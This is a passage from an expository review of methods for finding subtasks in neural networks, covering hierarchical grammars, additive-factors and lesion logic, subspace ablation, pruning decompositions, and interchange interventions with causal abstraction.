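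For such grammars, the exact method is the inside–outside algorithm. The inside pass calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of tokens. Some of these possibilities are false. For example, three tokens may look like the children of one symbol when the first ends one group and the other two form the next. The outside pass starts at the top and uses the rest of the sentence to rule out such mistakes. Like belief propagation, the full algorithm has L − 1 steps up and L steps down, but each step has to consider many ways of dividing the sentence.

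Parley trained transformers to predict only the last token of a sentence. The test sentences all had 27 tokens, which requires every symbol to have three children and happens in only about one training sentence in 8,000. The transformers learned in four stages. Parley probed for three hidden symbols, and one more became readable at each stage after the first:

| Stage | Training steps at the checkpoint | Newly readable hidden symbol | What the prediction uses |
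|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | None of the three that Parley probed | The two tokens before the last, without knowing whether the sentence ends in a pair or a triple |
| 1b | 16,384 | The parent of tokens 22–24 | The same two tokens, knowing that it ends in a triple |
| 2 | 262,144 | The parent of tokens 19–21 | The rules that cover the last nine tokens |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | The symbol above the first nine tokens | The rules that cover the whole sentence |

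Parley used the grammar to calculate the expected loss at each stage, and the learning curves had plateaus near these values. For large alphabets, confusing pairs with triples in stage 1a adds about (1 − f) ln 2 to the loss, where f is the fraction of possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. The added loss is about 0.52 when f = ¼. When the grammar allows every pair and triple, f = 1 and the confusion adds no loss. These stages have a firmer basis than those of a pretrained model, because theory predicts where the plateaus should be before anyone looks inside the network.

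Parley also probed the networks layer by layer. When every training sentence had the same tree shape, a probe of a three-layer transformer could read the best prediction for stage 1 after layer 1, for stage 2 after layer 2, and for stage 3 after layer 3. In this case, one could reasonably say that each layer handles one level.

Training on varied trees gave a different arrangement. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, probes for the symbol above the first nine tokens reached their full accuracy at about the middle layer. The prediction of the last token then gradually improved over the second half, as it should in a downward, or outside, pass. Layer 5 therefore belongs to the downward half of the 6-layer network but the upward half of the 12-layer network.

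Parley conjectures that varied trees require at least L + 1 layers, which is four here because L = 3. Three-layer transformers didn't reach the best possible loss, even with wider activations, various training settings and about ten million training steps. This suggests that three layers are too few, but training may have missed a three-layer solution. Parley tested only one value of L, so the result can't distinguish L + 1 from another formula that gives four, such as 2L − 2. Training was better and more stable with 6 layers, and the learning curves for 6 and 12 layers were almost identical.

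### Levels, steps and layers

The next table compares the three counts. The steps are those of the exact algorithm, and the researchers chose the number of layers.

| Experiment | Levels of rules | Steps | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues, missing token | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Doshi and colleagues, mixed languages | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Doshi and colleagues, unmixed languages | 4 | 5 (shortcut) | 8 |
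| Parley, fixed tree | 3 | 5, or 4 with the shortcut | 3 |
| Parley, varied trees | 3 | 5 | 6 or 12 |

A network can succeed with fewer layers than the algorithm has steps, because one layer may combine several steps or compute two things at once. A network with more layers than steps can spread the computation over more layers than it needs. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to the number of subtasks, even when the data and the best algorithm are known exactly.

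Giving the network as many layers as the data have levels doesn't guarantee a match either. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) trained a GPT-2-style transformer of depth 5 on a Random Hierarchy Model of depth 5. The first two layers matched the levels cleanly, but the third and fourth matched less cleanly. The correspondence is easier to obtain in convolutional networks because their architecture encourages this decomposition, with each layer combining neighbouring inputs much as the tree does. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of such a network can learn a stand-in for the rules at the corresponding level.

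These grammars also have a definite number of levels only because the researchers fixed L. Phrases in natural language can contain other phrases with no fixed limit. Jerad, Svete and colleagues note in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, standard transformers can't recognise context-free languages, the broader class that allows such nesting. Results for L = 3 or 4 may therefore be weak evidence of how a language model handles deeply nested sentences.

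### Whether the network uses the hidden symbols

Most of the evidence about steps comes from probes and similarity measures. Garnier-Brun and colleagues probed each layer for the hidden symbols above a token. Accuracy was high for symbols up to the level that matched the layer, and lower for those above. They used the same kind of probe on every layer and trained each probe for the same amount, so the probes alone can't explain the difference between layers. But a network could compute information that a probe can read and then not use it. They warn that their four-layer design does not exactly explain what the trained transformers do.

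*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a simpler hierarchy, sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but ablating the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the output. Performance did collapse when one attention connection to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked. These transformers had only two layers with one attention head each, so larger ones may behave differently.

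In the example grammar, belief propagation predicts "a" after "abccbcc" because the third symbol at level 1 is p. If that symbol were q, the parent would have to be X, the last symbol at level 1 would be r, and the prediction would change to "c". A stronger test would be to overwrite a transformer's belief in p with a belief in q and check for this change. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports such a test on a simpler structure, in which one hidden cause produces two visible tokens. Changing the represented cause shifted the belief about the cause and the prediction of the other token together, as Bayes's rule requires. Doshi and colleagues and Parley didn't intervene on beliefs in this way, so their evidence for separate upward and downward steps is weaker than their evidence that the hidden symbols are present.

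## Testing whether two subtasks run on separate parts

A probe may find information that a network never uses, so it can't show whether two subtasks run on separate parts. Psychologists studied a similar question with little more than reaction times. They made a task harder in two ways and looked at how the delays combined.

### Adding up delays

In 1969, the psychologist Saul Sternberg introduced the additive-factors method. Suppose people press a button to identify a digit on a screen, which normally takes them 400 milliseconds. Blurring the digit adds 50 milliseconds, and rearranging the buttons adds 80. The informative case is the one with both changes:

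| Condition | Time if the stages are separate | Time if they share a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 400 | 400 |
| Blurred digit | 450 | 450 |
| Rearranged buttons | 480 | 480 |
| Both changes | 530 | 580 |

If people recognise the digit and then choose a button, the response time is the sum of two durations. The blur lengthens the first and the new buttons lengthen the second, so together they add 130 milliseconds to the average response time, even if the two durations tend to rise and fall together from trial to trial.

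A combined delay of 180 milliseconds suggests that both changes affect the same stage. Suppose the stage normally takes 80 milliseconds. Doubling its work adds 80 milliseconds, and slowing the work by a factor of 1.625 adds 50. With both changes, the stage takes 80 × 2 × 1.625 = 260 milliseconds, 180 more than usual.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, discusses the effects of sleep deprivation. Losing sleep substantially changed the delay caused by a degraded stimulus, but hardly changed the delay caused by an unfamiliar pairing of stimuli and responses. This suggests that sleep loss affects how people identify the stimulus rather than how they select a response. The number of trials on which people failed to respond showed nearly the same pattern.

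The same work sets out a broader criterion, separate modifiability. Two parts of a process are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence is a pair of manipulations, one that affects only part A and one that affects only part B. If each part has its own measure, the effect of each manipulation on both measures matters. If the first manipulation leaves B's measure unchanged, that measure might be insensitive, but this is less likely if the second manipulation changes it. An imprecise experiment can also miss a real change, so failing to find an effect isn't enough to show that there is none.

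When both parts affect a single measure, the test also depends on how their contributions combine. Durations add up, but probabilities of success often multiply. Suppose a correct answer needs two independent stages that each succeed 90% of the time, so accuracy is 81%. Reducing either stage's success rate to 60% lowers accuracy to 54%, a drop of 27 points. Reducing both lowers it to 36%, a drop of 45 points. An analyst who expected the two drops to add up to 54 points would wrongly conclude that the stages interact.

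Sternberg also warns against treating a sequence of stages as a map of physical parts. He uses "stage" to mean a function that takes place during some period of time. If someone reads two unrelated words in turn, the same part of the brain may well process both. Additive delays are therefore evidence of separate operations, but not necessarily of separate physical parts.

### When additive delays mislead

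Even when delays add, one operation may not finish before the next begins. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that serial and parallel models can predict the same reaction times. For example, two jobs might need 280 and 300 milliseconds of work. One worker can do them in turn, or divide effort equally between them until one is finished and then work only on the other. Alternatively, two workers can each take a job. The table shows when both jobs are done, and how this changes when the jobs need 50 and 80 milliseconds more work.

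| Arrangement | No extra work | First job +50 | Second job +80 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, in turn | 580 | 630 | 660 | 710 |
| One worker, splitting effort | 580 | 630 | 660 | 710 |
| Two workers | 300 | 330 | 380 | 380 |

The additive-factors test can distinguish two workers from one, because with two workers the delays of 30 and 80 milliseconds combine to only 80. It can't distinguish the two ways of using one worker. In a related example from Sternberg, total reaction times can't distinguish a system that alternates between bits of processes A and B from one that does all of A and then all of B.

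In McClelland's cascade model (1979), every process passes on its output continuously, so no stage has to finish before the next one starts. Each output moves towards its current input at its own rate. To see how this can imitate stages, suppose three processes have time constants of 200, 20 and 20 milliseconds, where a time constant is the time an output takes to cover about 63% of the distance to a steady input. If a person responds when the last output reaches 90% of its final value, the response takes about 503 milliseconds.

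```
time constants (ms)     added delay (ms)
200, 40, 20                   24
200, 20, 50                   36
200, 40, 50                   60
```

All three processes run the whole time, but the delays still add up because each process adds a nearly fixed lag to the final output. *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages* (Stafford and Gurney, 2011) makes the same objection using models of the Stroop task. A simpler problem is that two manipulations can affect the same stage and still give additive delays, for example if each adds a separate piece of work to that stage.

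Measurements from the middle of the process can help distinguish these cases. A worker who does the jobs in turn finishes the first after 280 milliseconds, while one who splits their effort finishes it after 560. In some models with random durations, however, even these intermediate times match. To test for a cascade, researchers can check whether a later process starts to respond before an earlier one has finished. The lateralised readiness potential, an electrical sign that the brain is preparing to move one hand, can help with this test. Sternberg also uses it in an example of two neural processes running in parallel.

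He also discusses recordings from single neurons in monkeys performing a task with three proposed stages. Changing how stimuli mapped onto responses seemed to affect only the middle stage. But the researchers recorded one neuron at a time, and a stage presumably involves many neurons that become active at slightly different moments. Researchers still have to decide whether the stage ends when the first neuron becomes active, when the last one does, or at the average time.

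Townsend and others developed tests that vary the difficulty of both subtasks and compare the shapes of the resulting reaction-time distributions. These tests can distinguish more arrangements of the subtasks than comparing average reaction times can. They generally assume that each manipulation affects only its own subtask, so they still require separate modifiability.

### What lesions can show

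The effects of damage to a system are more direct evidence about its physical parts. *Methods for modular modelling* (2011) treats the additive-factors method and cognitive neuropsychology, which studies people with brain damage, as complementary ways to look for modules.

A lesion that impairs task A and spares task B is weak evidence that the tasks run on separate parts, since A may just be more demanding. Suppose both tasks use the same 100 cells, and A needs any 90 of them while B needs any 60. Removing 20 cells stops A but not B. No lesion in this system can stop B and spare A. If neuropsychologists find a second lesion that impairs B and spares A, they have a double dissociation and can reject the explanation that A is just more demanding.

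The usual conclusion from a double dissociation between A and B is that they depend on different modules. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that this doesn't follow, using a network that read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to the meaning, and another formed a loop that cleaned up errors in the meaning. The network used both for every word. Damage to the first set impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the loop did the opposite.

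Concrete words had more features than abstract words in this network's representation of meaning. The loop could use these features to repair a faulty meaning, so damage to the main route impaired concrete words less. Concrete words also relied more on the loop, so damage to the loop impaired them more. The network had two parts that did different things, but neither was a module for concrete or abstract words. Plaut also warned that lesions of equal size can have very different effects, which makes it risky to base a theory on a few striking patients.

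Jonas and Kording found a similar problem when they damaged the microprocessor that had produced the misleading tuning curves. They removed its 3,510 simulated transistors one at a time while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games, so some transistors seemed to belong to a single game.

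Removing certain transistors did stop individual games, but it was wrong to label those transistors by game. A transistor contributes to a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that isn't specific to any game. A game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor supports. If removing one transistor stops only the first of two games and removing another stops only the second, the result is a double dissociation. This shows that the games' requirements differ somewhere, but not that the chip has a part for each game. Testing other games would probably have made different transistors seem specific to one game.

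More generally, Sternberg distinguishes comparing the effects of lesions on two tasks from dividing one task into subtasks. Inferring subtasks from the comparison requires a theory of how the system does each task, and the double dissociation itself gives little support to that theory.

### Parts that no single neuron reveals

Lesion studies can also fail to find a separation that exists, because they usually remove whole cells or regions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate subspaces instead. They used three increasingly flexible tests. Two neurons with activations n₁ and n₂ are enough to illustrate them, if a matters only for one task and b only for another:

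```
test                  activations                   how to recover a and b
single neurons        n₁ = a,       n₂ = b          read each neuron
rotation              n₁ = a + b,   n₂ = a − b      half the sum, half the difference
general linear map    n₁ = a + b,   n₂ = b          n₁ − n₂, and n₂
```

In the rotation example, removing either neuron damages both tasks. But a and b lie along perpendicular directions, so an analyst can rotate and rescale the axes to find each one and remove it alone. In the last example, the directions for a and b are 45 degrees apart. Rotation preserves that angle, so separating them requires a map that also stretches or skews the space. Each test includes the ones above it as special cases. Saha and colleagues limited how unevenly the general map could stretch the space, and kept a third, residual subspace for everything that belonged to neither task.

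They trained recurrent networks, which update the same units again at each time step. After finding a subspace for each task, they set its coordinates to zero at every step and measured accuracy on new trials. They summarised the results in a double dissociation index:

```
index = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy
        − larger of the two unintended drops
        (or 0, if this is negative)
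```

One set of networks saw moving coloured dots, in effect, and had to report either the motion or the colour. Average accuracies for these networks were as follows:

| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6) from the smaller intended drop (31.4) gives 27.8 points, or an index of about 0.28. The index can approach 1 in principle, but guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so an ablation that reduces performance to chance can't score above about 0.37. This makes scores hard to compare across tasks with different chance levels.

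Only the general linear map separated motion from colour in these networks. With single neurons and rotations, the index stayed near zero.

The main experiment used networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared a task where the network must give the direction opposite to a stimulus with one where it must indicate which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used tanh units and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

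| Test | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks had many specialised units, so even the simplest test could separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, most units varied during both tasks, and removing the more specialised ones did too much damage to the other task. A more thorough search for the best groups of tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation reveals a separation that an analyst who tested only neurons would have missed.

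The softplus scores also show that the search doesn't always find the best split. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, yet the score fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with linear maps. A low score may therefore mean that the search missed a good split.

### Whether the search creates the separation

Saha and colleagues trained their maps to find a subspace sufficient for each task. During training, they saved the version of the maps that scored best on an approximation of the dissociation index. A search with this much freedom might produce a strong apparent split even in a network that doesn't run the tasks on separate parts.

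They tested this in ten of the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained after shuffling the correct answers scored 0.010, so the maps' flexibility alone doesn't produce the higher index. But shuffled answers leave nothing consistent to learn, so this control doesn't show what happens when two learnable tasks use the same parts of the network.

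Other pairs from the 11 tasks are a better control for that. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli presented either together or with a delay between them. In another, it compared stimuli with or without a distracting set. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for such pairs was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

These failures are also evidence against the possibility that a subspace contains little more than the signal each network receives to identify the current task. Removing such a subspace could stop one task and spare another even if both used the same parts of the network afterwards. But every task has its own signal, so the overlapping pairs should then have separated too.

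The results make it unlikely that the split is an artifact of the search. They don't show that the split is unique, since other subspaces might pass the same test. The two subspaces leave out part of the computation. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual subspace reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%. Setting coordinates to zero can also put a network into a state it never normally reaches, a problem that interchange interventions are meant to reduce.

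In these networks, activity along one direction predicted the strength of the motion quite well (R² = 0.77), and activity along another did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ablation was needed to show that the networks, like the bracket-sequence transformers, didn't depend on the directions that a probe could read.

The results for pretrained vision and language models are weaker evidence, because Saha and colleagues didn't use ablation there. They trained one subspace to place pictures of the same scene close together, and another to do this for pictures in the same artistic style. They then checked whether each new picture's nearest neighbours shared its scene or style.

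With a general linear map, the style subspace in Swin-Base, a vision transformer, yielded about 16 times as many style matches as the content subspace. The content subspace yielded about five times as many scene matches as the style subspace. With groups of single neurons, both ratios were close to 1. ResNets were the main exception, because their style matches were poor in every test. A similar experiment separated grammar from meaning in three language models.

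The vision result did not appear with random labels, or in an attempt to separate an image's content from its category, which the content already determines. So the models contain the information in a separable form. But nobody removed the content subspace to see whether the model could still judge style. Saha and colleagues suggest this kind of test as a next step. Until someone does it, the vision and language results are closer to successful probes than to double dissociations.

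### Splitting a classifier into components

Clustering the weights doesn't take into account what the parts do. To look for parts that do a particular job, researchers can instead prune the network, removing units that the job doesn't need. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) did this with classifiers. For each class, they started with a copy of the whole network and learned which units to remove, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. To classify an input, they ran all the resulting components and chose the class whose component gave the highest score.

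Their definition of a successful decomposition has two main conditions. The first is that the components together must usually agree with the original network on inputs near its decision boundaries, where a small change to the input can change the chosen class. Even a badly damaged network might give the same answer as the original on easy inputs far from a boundary. The experiments used the 20% of inputs on which the original network's top two scores were closest, and allowed disagreement on at most 10% of them, including a margin for sampling error.

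The components must also use sufficiently different units. Lee and colleagues divided the number of units that two components share by the number that at least one of them uses, and required the result to be at most 0.5 for every pair. They also required each component to lose at least 30% of the original units.

The following results are for BERT-small, a language transformer, sorting text into 14 categories:

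| Pruning method | Disagreement near boundaries | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| Wanda, removing individual weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 |
| Mutual information, removing whole units | 34.9% | 0.87 |

Wanda is a standard pruning method based on the size of weights and activations. When it removed individual weights, the pruned networks reproduced the original decisions almost perfectly, but only because Wanda kept nearly the same network for all 14 classes. Agreement with the original decisions is therefore not enough to show that the classes run on separate parts. Low overlap is not enough either, because 14 random fragments of a network could have little in common and classify nothing correctly.

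The overlap of 0.36 is only slightly above what chance would produce. Each component kept half of the units, and two randomly chosen halves have an expected overlap of one third, because they share a quarter of all the units and together cover three quarters. In the most similar pair of learned components, each shared about 53% of its units with the other. The masks avoided the near-total overlap of the other methods, but they didn't divide the network into separate pieces.

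Lee and colleagues report that language transformers can usually satisfy their conditions but vision models can't. In ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, making the components more distinct increased their disagreement with the original model, and restoring agreement made the components nearly identical. Lee and colleagues suggest that vision models share more features between classes.

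The split between language and vision is less clear than this summary implies. The same BERT-small model failed when it sorted news into four categories, with 21% disagreement near the boundaries. Both vision models used the same set of small photographs with ten classes. The language evidence is therefore one success and one failure, and differences in the data or the number of classes could explain as much of the results as the difference between text and images.

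Dividing a network by class is also different from dividing it by subtask. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) had already used pruning to look for subtasks. In one experiment, a network had to find the odd one out of four images. The other three images each showed one shape inside another and touching it, so the network could solve the problem by checking "inside" and "touching" separately.

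They pruned the network to leave a part that could judge "inside" but not "touching". They then removed this part from the original network and tested what remained. If the subtasks use separate parts, the pruned network should do better when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule, and the remainder should do better when the odd image breaks the "touching" rule. Testing the remainder matters because learning what to prune is a kind of training, so it might create a working "inside" detector that the original network didn't rely on.

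Many of the models showed this pattern, though most didn't separate the subtasks perfectly. The experiments covered two kinds of ResNet, a vision transformer and BERT-small. The vision models that Lee and colleagues couldn't divide by class may therefore belong to families that can be divided by subtask. Lepori and colleagues trained their vision models without dropout because dropout makes networks more robust to losing a subnetwork. The same subtasks could therefore look less separate in a network trained with dropout.

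## Testing a proposed set of subtasks by intervention

Ablation and pruning can show that two subtasks depend on different parts of a network, but not what either part computes. If an analyst thinks a part holds the sum of two numbers, a more direct test is to put a different sum there and see whether the output changes as it should. To predict the change, the analyst has to propose a whole algorithm. The test therefore compares an algorithm with its implementation, which are two of Marr's levels of description.

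### Swapping one value between two inputs

Programs 1 and 2 both compute (a + b) · c, but they respond differently to an interchange intervention. This test runs the program on a base input and uses a second input, the source input, to supply a replacement value.

```
              base (1, 2, 3)              source (4, 1, 2)
Program 1     s = 3           output 9    s = 5           output 10
Program 2     p = 3, q = 6    output 9    p = 8, q = 2    output 10
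```

The analyst runs the base input again, but overwrites one intermediate value with its value from the source:

```
Program 1, s = 5 from the source      5 · 3 = 15
Program 2, p = 8 from the source      8 + 6 = 14
Program 2, q = 2 from the source      3 + 2 = 5
```

Suppose an unfamiliar network computes the same function, and an analyst thinks a group of neurons holds a + b. If the analyst is right, swapping that group's activations should give 15. If the output is 14, the group more likely holds a · c.

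The test works only if the rival algorithms make different predictions. With (4, 2, 3) as the source, which differs from the base only in a, Program 1 gives 6 · 3 = 18 and Program 2 gives 12 + 6 = 18. An analyst who used only sources like this could not tell the programs apart.

Activations can also pass the test for a sum when they hold only the numbers being added. In Program 1, replacing both a and b before the addition gives (4 + 1) · 3, which is again 15.

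Every value in a swap comes from a real run, but the swap may combine values that never occur together in an ordinary run. For example, no ordinary run of Program 2 with whole-number inputs has both p = 8 and c = 3.

### Causal abstraction

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds on a general definition of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. The analyst writes the algorithm as a list of variables, with a rule for computing each one. An alignment map specifies which activations stand for each variable and how to translate those activations into the variable's value.

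There are two ways to work out the effect of a change. One is to change the network's activations, let it finish, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the input and the change first, and then run the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both ways give the same result for every input and every change:

```
translate( network run on x with change i )
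    =  algorithm run on translate(x) with change translate(i)
```

A large network has too many possible changes to test them all, so researchers usually test a sample of swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 60% is poor evidence for an algorithm. The score also measures only final outputs, whereas the full definition covers the intermediate variables too.

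### Learning where the variables are

A network can fail this test merely because the analyst looked for the variables in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂
h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂
the output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8
```

Suppose an analyst assumes that neuron h₁ represents x₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping x₁ should give "true and true", which is true. But h₁ is 0.60 for the source and h₂ is 0.94 for the base, for a total of 1.54, so the output is false. The network fails the test even though it gives the right answer for all four ordinary inputs.

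The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes x₁ and x₂. If the analyst rotates the activations back, the new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the x₁ coordinate and then undoing the analyst's rotation gives the same activations as the input (1, 1). The total is then 1.88, and the output is true. With this alignment map, the network passes the test for every swap.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds rotations like this automatically. The analyst chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The underlying hypothesis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, is that the activations divide into perpendicular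 subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, introduced a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

### An algorithm inside BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a version of BERT, a transformer with 12 layers. The network had to decide whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word, and it had learned to do this perfectly. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, because people who are not playing sitars might still be playing other instruments.

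The researchers proposed an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the original word implies its replacement. The algorithm outputs the relation between the words, reversing it if the sentences contain a negation. They also tested two simpler algorithms, each with only one variable, that compute the rest in a final step. DAS searched the 768 activations of a special token that BERT uses to produce its answer.

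The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy when each variable had 256 dimensions:

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of the original word only | 88% | 96% | 88% |

The proposed algorithm matched layer 9 perfectly. Aligning its variables with individual neurons instead of rotated directions gave only 51%. (Geiger and colleagues also report a brute-force search over groups of neurons, but all nine of its scores are identical to those they give for a different task, so one set may be a copying error.)

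Despite the perfect score, BERT might not compute the relation between the two words until after layer 9. Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the subspace for this relation and could split the subspace into the identities of the two words with 98% accuracy. Replacing both words with those from another input also replaces the relation between them, just as replacing a and b replaces their sum, so the score could be perfect even if layer 9 represented only the words.

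The evidence was stronger for a small feedforward network that received four objects and judged whether the left pair and the right pair were both equal or both unequal. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found variables for both equalities with 100% accuracy, compared with at most 73% for alignments based on individual neurons. An attempt to find the identity of the first object inside the subspace for the left-hand equality scored 51%, about chance. This network does seem to have computed the equality by its first layer.

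These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because they are the best of three runs and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same swaps they used to train the rotations.

The researchers also tried DAS on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues saw the experiment as evidence that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But the results for wide networks suggest that a search through enough random structure can make a network appear to follow an algorithm for a task it can't do.

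### Counting the explanations that pass

A successful test would be much better evidence if only one explanation could pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They examined two common strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting its neurons, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the activations, as in DAS.

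Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was valid if each gate gave the right value for its neuron whenever it received the values assigned to the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

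One circuit can have many interpretations because even a simple neuron can have more than one. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if an analyst counts any activation above 0.5 as true, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Both descriptions are correct for every input. The choice for one neuron limits the choices for the neurons after it, but the number of combinations can still grow quickly. If six neurons each had three interpretations and the choices were independent, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

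The count leaves out interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. It also leaves out gates whose values depend on several neurons, so the true number is higher.

The other strategy started with algorithms. XOR can be written as "at least one, but not both", or as "the left without the right, or the right without the left". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 equivalent formulas that a network of this depth could implement, but tested only two of them. They tried aligning the intermediate steps with every possible group of neurons and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. (This number excludes mappings that only cover a smaller set of activations than another one does.) Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for either one.

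Altogether, this network of six hidden neurons had 45,702 explanations. Most are incompatible, because they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanatory pluralism doesn't easily resolve the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues chose explanations that cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way.

### How the number changes with size and training

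Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had many more explanations. They trained networks with two hidden layers on various logic gates and increased the width of each hidden layer from two to five neurons. The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings grew from 8 to 3,700. These numbers could have fallen instead, since a large network may need only a small fraction of its neurons for a simple task.

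These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The medians for circuits are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

Training on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the average number of explanations for each gate fell as the number of gates trained together rose from one to four, and did not change significantly between four and six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network trained on more tasks should use its activations more efficiently and have less spare capacity for redundant ways of doing the same task.

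They also considered whether there were so many explanations because the networks had learned the gates imperfectly. They varied when training stopped and concluded that training might account for some of the explanations but probably not all. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. It had no significant effect on the number of perfect mappings.

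The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. It had 784 inputs, followed by two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and an output. They could not search the whole network, so they cut it at the first three-neuron layer and searched only the small end section. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output.

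Any valid circuit in the large section can connect to any of these 3,209, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the large section has at least one. It does, because the paper's definition counts the entire large section as a circuit. This minimum would be in doubt only if the definition also required circuits to be small.

The MNIST result shows that a large network can have thousands of valid circuits. But the researchers counted alternative circuits only within a small section, about the size of the XOR network, and didn't count interpretations or algorithms there. The result therefore gives little indication of how many explanations a search of the large section would find.

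A single toy network is enough to disprove the claim that these criteria always produce a unique explanation. It can't show how many explanations a language model has, because some differences between the two suggest fewer explanations and others suggest more. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation has to be right in only four cases, apart from any noise. A language model has far more inputs that could rule out a wrong explanation. It also learns many tasks at once, which reduced the number of explanations in the small networks, but it has far more neurons, which increased the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

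### When the alignment map can be anything

The mappings in the XOR network used groups of individual neurons, and DAS normally uses rotations. The definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated alignment maps, and these can make a network appear to run an algorithm that it doesn't.

Suppose a network runs Program 2 and holds p, q and c at the same time. An analyst can describe its state with three other numbers:

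```
s = (p + q) / c        f = p / (p + q)        c
```

The analyst can recover p and q from these numbers as long as neither c nor p + q is zero. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives s = 3, f = 1/3 and c = 3. The source input (4, 1, 2) gives s = 5. Replacing only the base value of s with 5 and converting back gives p = 5 and q = 10. The network adds these and outputs 15, as Program 1 predicts.

The analyst could conclude that the network computes a + b, although Program 2 only adds two products. The alignment map makes this possible by dividing before the swap and multiplying after it.

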